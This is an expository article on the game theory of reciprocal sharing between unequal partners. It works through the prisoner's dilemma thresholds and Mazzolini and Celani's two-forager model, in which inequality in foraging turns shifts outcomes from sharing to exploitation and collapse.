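# Unequal partners and the stability of reciprocal sharing

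## What reciprocal sharing requires, and the ways two partners can be unequal

In reciprocal sharing, one partner gives up part of a resource now because it expects the other to provide something later. People share food, money and labour this way. Among other animals, sharing outside the family is rare, though *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) lists chimpanzees, wild dogs, hyenas and vampire bats as species that do it. Biologists and economists study the practice mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of their models give both partners the same abilities and payoffs. Real partners usually differ in strength, wealth or how often they do the work. Player asymmetry is the general name for any lasting difference of this kind.

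When two foragers share what they find and each finds food about half the time, each gives about as much as it receives and is less likely to go hungry on a night when it finds nothing. If one forager does most of the finding, it gives on most nights and receives on few. Its partner benefits from continuing to share, but the more successful forager has much less reason to continue, and may have none.

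### Sharing as a repeated dilemma

Sharing poses a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, here by sharing, or to defect by keeping what they have. Four payoffs describe the results:

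- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the partner cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the partner defects.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Each player does better by keeping everything (defecting) whatever the partner does, getting T instead of R if the partner shares and P instead of S if the partner defects. Both therefore defect and end up with P when they could have had R. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry points out that the payoffs need not be symmetric. Each player i can have its own Tᵢ, Rᵢ, Pᵢ and Sᵢ, and the argument holds without comparing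 one player's payoffs with the other's.

Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can respond to a defection in a later round. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that the same partners meet for another round. The expected number of rounds, or time horizon, is then 1/(1 − w), which is two rounds at w = 0.5 and ten at w = 0.9. The partners must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, so neither would risk losing future cooperation by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

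Tit-for-tat, the most famous strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in the early 1980s, but it is now less highly regarded. One mistake between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of alternating defections, and in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design, the strategy came fourteenth out of fifty. Grim, a harsher strategy, cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good. It is a poor way to treat a partner who makes mistakes, but it is very useful for analysis because it applies the heaviest available penalty to defection, which makes it possible to work out the most that threats can achieve.

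Researchers disagree about how often animals play such games. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, use "reciprocity" only for exchanges in which a partner could gain immediately by cheating and in which partners regulate the exchange by withholding help from cheaters. They cite a review that found firm evidence of reciprocity to be rare in animal societies, and they question whether many encounters in nature resemble the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game still gives a clear account of the incentives that sharing would need.

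### The partner with least to gain sets the limit

A player who faces Grim has two courses worth comparing. It can share in every round and collect R each time, which is worth R(1 + w + w² + …) = R/(1 − w). Or it can defect now, collect T once, and live with P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying by (1 − w) and rearranging gives the condition for player i:

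**w ≥ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)/(Tᵢ − Pᵢ)**

The numerator, T − R, is what a player gains immediately by defecting. The denominator, T − P, is the difference between the payoff from defecting on a partner who shares and the payoff when neither shares. If T is 1 and P is 0, the condition becomes w ≥ 1 − R, the form it takes in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). The sucker's payoff, S, doesn't appear because a defector can't restore cooperation with Grim. Against tit-for-tat, a player could defect once and then cooperate to restore mutual sharing, receiving T and then S, so a second condition applies: w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

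Equal partners have the same threshold, but unequal partners each have their own. Sharing requires both thresholds to be met, so the higher one determines whether it can last. The example of the foragers shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Suppose a round lasts six nights, exactly one forager finds food each night, and each decides at the start of the round whether to share its finds. A finder that shares loses 1 unit per find, and a hungry partner gains 3. The payoffs below are gains and losses relative to each forager eating only its own finds, so P is always 0.

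| Finds per round | Player | T | R | P | S | Lowest w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Either | 9 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 1/3 |
| 4 and 2 | Busier | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 2/3 |
| 4 and 2 | Other | 12 | 10 | 0 | −2 | 1/6 |
| 5 and 1 | Busier | 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 | none |
| 5 and 1 | Other | 15 | 14 | 0 | −1 | 1/15 |

Full sharing creates 12 units of gain per round in all three cases, and only the division between the partners changes. At w = 1/2, two equal foragers share because each gets 12 from cooperating and 9 from defecting. If one find moves from one forager to the other, the busier one gets 4 from sharing and 6 from stopping, so it stops. Its partner stands to gain 20 from sharing, but that larger gain does not change the busier forager's choice. At five finds to one, the busier forager loses by sharing even if the partnership never ends. The situation is then no longer a social dilemma,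 because one side prefers no sharing to full sharing.

Inequality makes sharing less stable when it raises what one partner gives up relative to what that partner gets back. Unequal payoffs alone don't do this. Doubling all four of one player's payoffs, for example, leaves that player's threshold unchanged because the factor of two cancels.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, derive the same rule for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which player i incurs a cost cᵢ to give the partner a benefit bᵢ. The critical w is the larger of c₁/b₂ and c₂/b₁. A player's willingness to cooperate therefore depends on its own cost and the benefit its partner can give, while the benefit it can give affects only the partner's willingness. They also prove that if any strategies can sustain cooperation by both unrelated players in every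 round, and remain best replies after every possible history, then Grim can do so too.

Their result concerns full cooperation, and partial sharing may survive where full sharing fails. In the five-to-one case, if the busier forager shares only two of its five finds while its partner still shares its one, the busier forager loses 2 and receives 3 per round, and its threshold falls to 2/3. Its partner still gains 5.

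The two partners may also value the future differently. Besides the chance of meeting again, w can stand for a discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, and this weight may differ between partners. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, notes that Grim is then an equilibrium only if each player's factor exceeds a threshold, so a patient partner cannot make up for an impatient one.

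### Where the inequality comes from

The partners in the example differ in **task frequency**, because one acts more often and so has more occasions to give. Mazzolini and Celani mention field studies of chimpanzees in which rank, age and sex affect how often an animal gathers food. A difference in **success probability** can produce the same pattern when both partners go out equally often but one comes back empty-handed more. Mazzolini and Celani's game of two foragers uses one parameter to represent either difference. Both differences affect the incentive to share in the same way, since a failed trip leaves nothing to give. They may differ in what a partner can infer, because a partner can't tell whether a forager who returns with nothing was unlucky or hid the food.

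**Size of benefit** differs when two partners act equally often but one's help is worth more than the other's. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses size of benefit as its measure of power. In the donation game, the partner who can give more is more tempted to stop, because it gets little in return.

**Endowment** is what each partner holds before anyone shares. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) models two people with unequal incomes who pay into a pot that is then split equally between them. If the same person is always richer, that person always pays in more than they get back, and sharing can't be sustained however patient the two are. If there is any chance that they will swap incomes, sharing can be sustained as long as both are patient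 enough, because the pot insures the richer person against becoming the poorer one. A wider income gap makes sharing easier to sustain when the rich must contribute a smaller fraction of their income than the poor. When the rich must contribute a larger fraction, a wider gap can make sharing easier or harder to sustain, particularly if swaps are unlikely.

**Control over the outcome** covers the remaining cases, such as who divides the food, who can punish and who can leave. Colnaghi and colleagues define power broadly as asymmetric control over another person's outcomes, and note that researchers have studied it through unequal punishment and unequal freedom to choose a partner. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski study something close to the second kind of advantage in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*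 and its follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, some players could punish harder than others. Both weak and strong players cooperated most readily with a strong partner. When weak met strong in the follow-up, both ended up cooperating at equally high levels, which shows that unequal control need not produce one-sided giving.

All five differences can arise from a player's surroundings or from the player itself. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, call the first kind ecological and the second genotypic. A forager may be able to give more because it lives on rich ground, which is an ecological difference, or because it is strong, which is a genotypic one. They model large populations in which each individual plays with a fixed number of neighbours and successful behaviour spreads. If payoffs only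 slightly affect which behaviour spreads, ecological differences average out, and the donation game behaves as if every player had the average benefit and cost. Under imitation, for example, cooperation tends to grow when the ratio of average benefit to average cost exceeds the number of neighbours plus two.

That result is compatible with the rule that the least motivated partner decides, because the two concern different questions. McAvoy and Hauert track how plain sharing and plain keeping spread through a whole population, where gains in one place can offset losses in another. In a lasting pair, if one partner would do better to quit, the other's gains don't offset that partner's loss. The averaging also broke down in their simulations once payoffs had a stronger influence.

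When partners differ genotypically, the way behaviour is passed on also matters. A weak player who imitates a strong one may start sharing but stays weak, so its gifts stay small, whereas the offspring of a strong sharer can inherit both the strength and the habit of sharing. McAvoy and Hauert show that copying and inheritance, which are mathematically identical in a symmetric game, can then lead to different results.

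### Inequity aversion

The thresholds so far involve only a player's own payoffs. Many people, and perhaps some animals, also care how their payoffs compare with others'. Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, is called disadvantageous when one has less than others and advantageous when one has more. Mazzolini and Celani call these the first-order and second-order forms. They list monkeys, dogs and crows among the animals that protest at getting less. As of 2019, they knew of experimental evidence for the second-order form in only one non-human animal, the chimpanzee.

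The ultimatum game shows both forms of aversion in humans. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Refusing a low offer fits disadvantageous aversion, and proposing an even split fits advantageous aversion. Both choices mean giving something up in the short run. But an even split alone does not prove that a player dislikes inequality. In Mazzolini and Celani's forager game, each player cares only about its own food, and some still split evenly because a well-fed partner is useful later.

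If foragers do dislike inequality, that changes the payoffs. When one forager makes four finds and its partner makes two, the busier forager gains 2 from sharing and its partner gains 10. If the busier forager minds that gap, the 2 is worth less to it and its threshold rises above 2/3. This prediction depends on what the partners compare, though. The busier forager might compare total food instead of gains from sharing, and by that measure it began the round ahead.

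It also depends on what they regard as fair. In a symmetric donation game, tit-for-tat keeps the two players' payoffs equal, which also makes them proportional. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) separates the two standards for unequal players. Equality would give both foragers the same gain, while proportional fairness would keep their gains in the ratio that full mutual sharing produces, which is one to five in this example.

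### What it means for one partner to dominate

When sharing between unequal partners fails, both may stop sharing. The other possibility is exploitation, a stable outcome in which one player shares and the other does not. This cannot happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma, even a repeated one, because the giver would receive S in every round and could get at least P by stopping. Exploitation therefore requires the giver to have some further reason to share.

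In Mazzolini and Celani's forager game, the giver has a reason to share because it depends on scraps from a partner who must stay healthy to gather them. Kinship can supply another reason. Zhang and colleagues consider relatives who value each other's payoffs in proportion to their relatedness. If relatedness is above the more productive player's ratio of cost to benefit but below the other's, the more productive player gains by giving no matter what the other does. It can no longer credibly threaten to stop, so the less productive player keeps everything. Their simulations of evolving populations show the same split, and the more productive individuals can end up with lower payoffs.

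The snowdrift game offers a third route. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and either can clear it for both. McAvoy and Hauert describe a case in which getting through is worth the effort of shovelling to one driver but not to the other. The first would rather dig alone than stay stuck, so the second, who would not, can wait.

Domination can also mean a population-wide convention in which the weaker partner gives and the stronger partner takes. Anyone who departs from it does worse as long as everyone else follows it. Who gives and who takes depends on which partner is stronger at the time, so an individual whose strength varies with circumstances may give one day and take the next. Colnaghi and colleagues found that strategies based on relative power bring an advantage in the repeated snowdrift game but not in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

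Conventions are hard to identify in the field. Leimar and McNamara describe speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In one experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, let another male settle there, and then released the first. The new owner won every time, as a convention of "owner wins" would predict. In later observations, however, a male that had left for a while usually took its patch back from the newcomer after a contest in the air. Leimar and McNamara think that owners mostly win because they fight better or value the patch more, rather than because the males follow a convention.

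## Two foragers who take unequal turns: when sharing gives way to exploitation

Exploitation can last in the two-forager game, unlike in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because a meal also determines whether the eater can find food later. A forager that takes more than half eats well today but leaves its partner too weak to forage. How much this harms the forager depends on how often its partner has the turn. Mazzolini and Celani published the game in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in November 2019. Vampire bats inspired it, but it is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution gives the degree of inequality at which sharing stops.

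### The rules of the game

Every round has four steps.

1. A random draw gives one player the turn to forage. The first player gets it with probability q = (1 + s)/2 and the second with probability 1 − q, where s is specialisation. At s = 0 they forage equally often, at s = 0.5 the first player has three turns in four, and at s = 1 it has every turn.
2. A healthy forager finds one unit of food. An exhausted forager finds nothing.
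3. The forager divides the food. It can share equally, or it can keep (1 + d)/2 and leave its partner (1 − d)/2, where d is the selfish premium. At d = 0.5 a selfish forager eats three quarters of the food, and at d = 1 it eats everything. The partner has no say.
4. Each player's health changes with the meal it has just had. A player that ate at least half a unit is healthy, and one that ate less is exhausted.

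Another round then follows with probability w. Mazzolini and Celani set the food supply so that half a unit is exactly enough to stay healthy. With one unit to divide, only an equal split leaves both players healthy. The results change if food is much scarcer or more plentiful.

A player is always in one of four states. The number in each state's label shows whose turn it is, and the letter shows whether that player is healthy (h) or tired (t).

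| State | Forager's choice | First player eats | Second player eats | Next state if the first player forages | Next state if the second player forages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1h | Share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1h | 2h |
| 1h | Keep more | (1 + d)/2 | (1 − d)/2 | 1h | 2t |
| 2h | Share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1h | 2h |
| 2h | Keep more | (1 − d)/2 | (1 + d)/2 | 1t | 2h |
| 1t or 2t | Either | 0 | 0 | 1t | 2t |

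The last row shows why selfishness can hurt the selfish player. When an exhausted player has the turn, nobody eats, so both players are exhausted and neither can ever find food again. An exhausted player can recover only if its healthy partner has the next turn and shares equally.

Each player wants as much food for itself as possible and doesn't care what its partner eats. It values food t rounds ahead at wᵗ of its full value, since wᵗ is the chance that the partnership lasts that long. A strategy specifies only whether a player shares when it is healthy and has the turn, regardless of what its partner did in earlier rounds.

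### When sharing pays

Suppose the first player forages more often than its partner, is healthy, and has the turn. If it keeps the larger portion, it eats d/2 more than it would after an equal split, and its partner ends the round exhausted. If the next draw gives the first player the turn again, it is healthy and has the same options as before, so its partner's exhaustion makes no difference to it. If the draw gives its partner the turn, the first player can expect an amount of food V from then on if the partner is healthy, and none if the partner is exhausted.

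There is another round with probability w, and the partner has the turn in it with probability 1 − q. A healthy partner is therefore worth w(1 − q)V today, and the first player gains by sharing when

**w(1 − q)V > d/2**

If both players always share, each eats half a unit in every round, so V = ½(1 + w + w² + …) = 1/(2(1 − w)). Putting this into the condition gives w(1 − q)/(1 − w) > d, or w > d/(d + 1 − q). Since 1 − q = (1 − s)/2, this becomes

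**w > 2d/(1 − s + 2d)**

The comparison needs to include only one selfish split, because in this kind of game a player that can't gain by departing from a plan once can't gain by departing from it repeatedly.

The same reasoning applies to the second player with q and 1 − q exchanged, which gives a threshold of 2d/(1 + s + 2d). This is lower than the first player's threshold whenever s is above zero, so whether sharing can last depends on the busier forager, just as it depended on the partner with least to gain in the general rule. Replacing s with its absolute value, |s|, covers the case in which the second player is busier, so both share when w > 2d/(1 − |s| + 2d).

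For two foragers to share, their time horizon must be longer than 1 + 2d/(1 − |s|), which increases as their turns become more unequal. With d = 0.5, foragers who take equal turns will share if they expect more than two rounds together. They must expect more than three if one of them takes three quarters of the turns, more than six if it takes 90%, and more than eleven if it takes 95%.

As long as the partner has some turns, a long enough partnership makes sharing worthwhile for both. In the earlier example, where one forager made five finds and the other made one, the busier forager lost by sharing even if the partnership never ended, because it could live on its own finds and lost nothing when its partner went hungry. But in Mazzolini and Celani's game, the busier forager can't look for food on its partner's turns, and one turn by an exhausted partner ends the food supply for good.

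### Sharing without retaliation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a long horizon favours sharing because a partner can retaliate. Mazzolini and Celani point out that ordinary reciprocity would fail in their forager game. Reciprocity in the donation game requires w > c/b, but an equal split takes d/2 from the forager and gives d/2 to its partner, so c equals b and w would have to exceed 1. Sharing still benefits the forager because the extra d/2 also keeps its partner able to find a whole unit later. Mazzolini and Celani think this mechanism is more plausible for animals because the players only have to recognise whether a partner is in good health, without remembering anything.

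The ability to retaliate would not make sharing easier. A busier forager that keeps the larger portion at every turn eats (1 + d)/2 each time until its partner has the turn, for an expected total of (1 + d)/(2(1 − wq)). The partner can't reduce this amount, because it is exhausted from the first selfish split onwards and never has food to withhold. Mutual sharing is worth more to the busier forager than this guaranteed amount exactly when w is above the threshold already derived, so even a strategy as harsh as Grim couldn't sustain full sharing in a shorter partnership.

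Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman had already shown, in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing* (2007), that reciprocal sharing can't evolve if an extra unit of food is worth the same to giver and recipient. It can evolve only if a hungry recipient gains more than a well-fed giver loses, and if the two change places while the gift is still remembered. Mazzolini and Celani count every unit of food equally, but their health threshold has a similar effect, because the last bit of an equal share keeps the partner able to forage.

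For unequal partners, Whitlock and colleagues also found two separate conditions that must both hold. Suppose one partner is well fed 90% of the time and the other 50%, independently of each other. The first is well fed while the other is hungry in 45% of rounds, and the reverse is true in only 5%, so the first has nine chances to give for every chance to receive. Each partner can accept sharing only up to a certain ratio of the loss from giving to the gain from receiving. The imbalance divides that limit by nine for the first partner and multiplies it by nine for the other. Whitlock and colleagues conclude that inequality makes reciprocity less likely to evolve, though relatives may still share.

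In both their model and the forager game, chance determines who can give. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, studied the effect of chance alone in a donation game where players move one at a time. In their simulations, cooperation was most likely to evolve when the players strictly alternated, and less likely when the order was irregular. Both players still had the same number of turns on average, so an unpredictable order can make cooperation less robust even without inequality. The forager game has an unpredictable order at every value of s below 1, including s = 0, and raising s adds inequality.

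Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, also have players act in turn, but in their game the players' behaviour changes the environment. A player who helps gives up c and provides the partner with a benefit, which is larger when the environment is rich than when it is poor. In the version they analyse most closely, mutual cooperation keeps the environment rich, and a defection makes it poor for the partner's next move. If the difference between the two benefits is greater than c, any strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. The reason is similar to the one in the forager game. A player who defects keeps c, but the benefit from its partner's next act of help falls by more than c, so the player ends up worse off even if the partner never retaliates.

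In simulated populations, Sun and colleagues found a cooperation rate of 48% when the environment responded to behaviour, compared with 28% when it was always rich and 13% when it was always poor. They add that taking turns can weaken this protection against defection, since the damage a defector does may fall mostly on the other player. Inequality has this effect in the forager game, where the busier forager becomes less likely to suffer from having exhausted its partner as that partner's turns become rarer.

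### Why the less active forager goes on sharing

Once the busier forager stops sharing, its partner must decide whether to share when it has a turn while still healthy. Keeping the larger portion gains the partner d/2 but exhausts the busier forager, who will probably have the next turn. If the partner shares, the busier forager stays healthy and leaves the partner (1 − d)/2 on each turn it takes. These leftovers continue until the partner's next turn, when the partner will be too weak to find anything. Their total value, counted from the busier forager's next turn, is (1 − d)/(2(1 − wq)).

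The next round takes place and goes to the busier forager with probability wq. The partner therefore shares when

wq(1 − d)/(2(1 − wq)) > d/2,

which simplifies to wq > d, or w > 2d/(1 + s). The busier forager, meanwhile, keeps the larger portion as long as w is below its own threshold for sharing, and that threshold is the same against a partner who shares. Taking the busier forager as the first player, the three outcomes are:

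| Outcome | Busier forager | Partner | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Shares | Shares | w > 2d/(1 − s + 2d) |
| Exploitation | Keeps more | Shares | 2d/(1 + s) < w < 2d/(1 − s + 2d) |
| Selfishness | Keeps more | Keeps more | w < 2d/(1 + s + 2 max(0, d − s)) |

Exploitation is possible only when the inequality in turns, s, exceeds the selfish premium, d. When s is below d, the selfish region ends exactly where sharing begins because of the last term in the selfish condition. Mutual selfishness is also an equilibrium in part of the sharing region, but Mazzolini and Celani choose sharing there because both players eat more when they share.

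As s rises and the turns become more unequal, the busier forager has less use for a healthy partner, so its threshold for sharing goes up. The partner depends more on the busier forager's health, so the threshold at which it will share with a selfish forager goes down. Exploitation occurs between these two thresholds, where the partner shares and the busier forager does not.

The outcome also depends on how much food a selfish forager leaves for its partner. At d = 1 it eats everything, so its partner gains nothing by keeping it healthy and has no reason to share with it. Exploitation therefore disappears. The algebra gives the same result, because s can't be greater than 1. Sharing is still possible at d = 1, but it takes a longer partnership. If the busier forager has 90% of the turns, sharing requires a horizon of more than eleven rounds, compared with six at d = 0.5. In a shorter partnership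 both foragers are selfish.

The partner cannot improve its position by refusing small portions. Mazzolini and Celani tested this by replacing the forager's free choice with an ultimatum game, and the outcomes stayed the same. A refusal would exhaust both players and end the food supply, so the partner always does at least as well by accepting. The busier forager knows this and can ignore a threat to refuse.

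Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, calls this kind of interest in another's condition a stake. In his model, two cooperating players each gain b − c per round, and one of them is about to die or drop out. Saving that partner at a one-time loss of a is worthwhile when (b − c)/(1 − w) > a, even if the partner never learns who helped. The exploited forager has the same kind of reason to share, because giving up d/2 preserves a source of food even without gratitude in return.

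Some experiments support the idea. Barclay reports that people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could help a partner anonymously between rounds. They were more willing to help a cooperative partner when the help kept that partner in the experiment than when it only raised the partner's payoff. For partners who defected, this made no difference. That result is compatible with exploitation in the forager game, where the exploited forager supports a selfish partner, because defectors in the experiments gave nothing. This corresponds to d = 1, where the forager game also predicts no support, whereas a selfish forager at d = 0.5 still leaves a quarter of the food. People were also less willing to save a partner when a good replacement was available, but the forager game has no replacements.

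A stake in the partner's survival matters less in other work. In the model in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, individuals can give varying amounts of help, which lowers the recipient's risk of dying. In groups of two, the paper reports substantial helping when individuals could reciprocate and very little when they couldn't, even though the first small amounts of help brought a benefit about 80 times their cost. Players in the forager game depend on each other much more heavily, because one selfish split is certain to exhaust the partner, and that partner's next turn is then certain to produce nothing.

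*New paper*, a 2023 post on a bat research website, argues that helping a friend survive makes the friend both more willing and more able to help in return, and that researchers have trouble separating the two effects. The forager game includes only the change in ability. If a well-treated partner also became more willing to share, the busier forager would have another reason to treat it well, but only to the extent that the busier forager needed the partner's food.

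### A worked example

If d = 0.5, a selfish forager eats three quarters of the food, and if w = 0.7, the partners expect about 3.3 rounds together. With equal turns, the threshold for sharing is 0.5, and both foragers share. Each expects 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.67, units of food.

Sharing continues as s rises until 1/(2 − s) reaches 0.7, at s ≈ 0.57, where the busier forager has about 79% of the turns. A healthy partner is then worth 0.7 × 0.21 × 1.67 ≈ 0.25 units to the busier forager, which equals its gain from a selfish split. At higher values of s, the busier forager keeps the larger portion. Its partner would share with a selfish forager whenever s is above about 0.43, so the game moves directly from sharing to exploitation.

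At s = 0.8, the busier forager takes 90% of the turns. If it takes the first turn, it expects 0.75/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.03 units and its partner expects 0.25/0.37 ≈ 0.68. Compared with mutual sharing, the busier forager gains 0.36 units and its partner loses 0.99. Their combined total falls by about a fifth, from 3.33 to 2.70.

The table repeats the calculation for several levels of inequality, always starting with the busier forager's turn. The last column gives the chance that food runs out because an exhausted player has to forage before the partnership would otherwise have ended.

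| s | Busier forager's turns | Outcome | Busier forager expects | Partner expects | Total | Chance that food runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Sharing | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 70% | Sharing | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 80% | Exploitation | 1.70 | 0.57 | 2.27 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 90% | Exploitation | 2.03 | 0.68 | 2.70 | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | Exploitation | 2.50 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 0 |

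The greatest waste occurs just after sharing stops. At s = 0.6 the busier forager gains only 0.04 units by not sharing, while its partner loses 1.10. Even more unequal turns then help both of them, because the exhausted partner has fewer turns in which it finds nothing. By s = 1 the total is back to its full value, though the busier forager gets three quarters of it.

Mazzolini and Celani describe exploitation as "for the satisfaction of both players". That is true in the sense of a Nash equilibrium, but the partner would much prefer mutual sharing. At s = 0.8, sharing would produce enough food to give the busier forager its 2.03 units and leave the partner 1.31, nearly twice what it gets when exploited. The rules don't allow this split because any portion below half a unit leaves its recipient exhausted, so the partial sharing that rescued the earlier five-to-one partnership is impossible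 here.

These boundaries shift considerably with the time horizon. At w = 0.9, or ten expected rounds, sharing lasts until the busier forager has about 94% of the turns. At w = 0.6, or two and a half rounds, sharing ends when the busier forager has two thirds of the turns, and both foragers are then selfish. The partner starts to share again only when the busier forager has more than about 83% of the turns. Below w = 0.5, when the foragers expect fewer than two rounds, both are selfish at every level of inequality.

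### How an exploited pair collapses

Exploitation is stable in the sense that neither player wants to change its strategy, but the arrangement can break down at any time. The busier forager's first selfish split leaves its partner exhausted, and the partner never recovers because the busier forager never shares equally. Both keep eating as long as the busier forager keeps getting the turn. The first time the partner has to forage, it finds nothing, both players end the round exhausted, and neither eats again.

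At s = 0.8 this happens in one in ten rounds that follow a selfish split. Allowing for the chance that the partnership ends first, the food runs out early in 0.07/0.37, or about 19%, of cases, and the pair's total food falls by the same proportion. Whenever the collapse comes, the pair loses the 3.33 units that a sharing pair could expect from that round onwards.

The busier forager takes this risk with its own future food as well as its partner's, but the partner's turn is rare enough, and the partnership short enough, that an extra quarter of a unit now is worth more. At s = 0.8 and d = 0.5, exploitation is an equilibrium only when the expected length of the partnership is between 2.25 and 6 rounds. If the partnership is expected to last longer, the risk is too great and the busier forager shares.

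The collapse also means the exploited partner rarely gets to share. It can share only while it is still healthy, before the busier forager's first turn. If the busier forager has the first turn, as it does nine times in ten at s = 0.8, the partner never finds food, and play and payoffs are exactly the same as if both players were selfish. The partner's willingness to share therefore matters only when it has the first turn. It then expects about 1.00 unit if it shares, against 0.81 if it keeps the larger portion whenever it can.

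Exploitation in the game therefore differs somewhat from the everyday picture of one partner who works and gives while the other takes. The busier forager does nearly all the foraging and also takes most of the food. Its partner contributes little, and soon nothing, and lives on portions too small to keep it fit to forage. Mazzolini and Celani's term describes how the players divide food when each has the chance, and gives little indication of how much food passes in each direction.

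At s = 1 there is no danger of collapse, because the partner never has to forage. But the busier forager also has no reason to share, however long its time horizon, because it will never need its partner's help. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes learning agents in a comparable position. One agent, the Possessor, always had the food and could pass some to a hungry Partner. When only its own energy needs guided its learning, the Possessor did not share, and training did not lengthen the time that both agents stayed alive. When the researchers made the Possessor's internal state depend partly on the Partner's, giving it a stake in the Partner's condition, it often passed food and both agents stayed well fed.

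## What the forager result depends on

The busier forager in the two-forager game shares because only an equal split keeps its partner able to find food. That reason holds only for a certain range of food supply, and only if a forager's health depends closely on its last meal. The solution also rests on the assumptions that foragers settle on the better of two possible equilibria and that exactly one of them finds food each night.

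### Too little food, or too much

So far, a successful trip has brought in one unit of food, and half a unit has kept a forager healthy. In the general version, a trip brings in A units and a forager needs at least θ units to stay healthy. An equal split gives the partner A/2 and a selfish split gives it A(1 − d)/2. Sharing has a later benefit only if the equal portion is enough and the selfish portion is not:

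**1 − d < 2θ/A ≤ 1**

Mazzolini and Celani show that the thresholds for w do not change within this window, because changing A multiplies every meal by the same factor. Outside the window, both foragers are selfish no matter how long they expect to stay together.

When food is too scarce, half a find can't keep anyone healthy, so a forager that splits equally gives up food and still ends up with an exhausted partner. With θ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, a find between two thirds of a unit and one unit can keep one forager healthy only if that forager takes three quarters of it.

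When food is too plentiful (two units or more), the leftovers from a selfish split are enough for the partner, so a selfish forager has a healthy partner without having to share. This selfishness does much less damage because nobody becomes exhausted and no food is lost. Two selfish foragers who take equal turns each eat half the food on average, as they would if they shared. If one has 90% of the turns, it eats 70% of the food.

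The standard game, with one unit per trip, lies on the lower edge of the window, so a 1% fall in the food supply would end sharing. The upper edge depends on the selfish premium. It is two units at d = 0.5 and 1.11 at d = 0.1, and there is no upper limit at d = 1. A small premium lets foragers share in shorter partnerships, but only within a narrow range of food supply. Mazzolini and Celani cite the example of chimpanzees, which share large prey more readily than small prey. This fits the lower edge but doesn't test the upper one.

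Sharing between herders similarly helps only within a range of losses. Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, simulated pairs of Maasai herders in East Africa who each start with 70 animals and need at least 64. Under a rule based on a Maasai custom called osotua, a herder who falls below 64 asks for animals, and the partner gives what they can without falling below 64 themselves. All herds survived very small losses and none survived very large ones, whichever rule the herders followed. In between, osotua kept herds alive longer than a system of loans and repayments, most clearly when a loss took 20–30% of a herd.

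The window in the forager game does not depend on s, so equal and unequal pairs need the same food supply. In other kinds of cooperation, inequality can change how hardship affects a pair. De Jaegher (2019), in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, studied two players who produce or defend something that benefits both. Conditions count as harsher when the second contributor adds more relative to the first. Between near-equals, harsher conditions can make cooperation possible when contributing is a heavy burden and undermine it when the burden is light. In a very unequal pair, the strong player may contribute alone while conditions are mild. Harsher conditions then have the opposite effect, making the strong player stop if the burden is heavy or bringing the weak player in if it is light.

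### When health is partly luck

Mazzolini and Celani also weakened the link between meals and health. With probability η, the noise level, chance alone decides whether a player is healthy; otherwise the usual rule applies. Exhaustion is therefore no longer permanent, because a player can recover by luck. They solved this version numerically for four combinations of s and d. As η rose, sharing required a higher w, and at η = 1 sharing was never beneficial. The results were the same whether the random draw usually produced good or bad health.

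The one-step comparison that gave the original threshold accounts for this. An equal split now improves the partner's health only with probability 1 − η, and every later benefit depends on the same uncertain link. The busier forager therefore shares when

**w(1 − η) > 2d/(1 − s + 2d)**

Noise affects this condition in the same way as a shorter partnership. The chance of a lucky recovery does not affect the condition, because that chance is the same after an equal split as after a selfish one.

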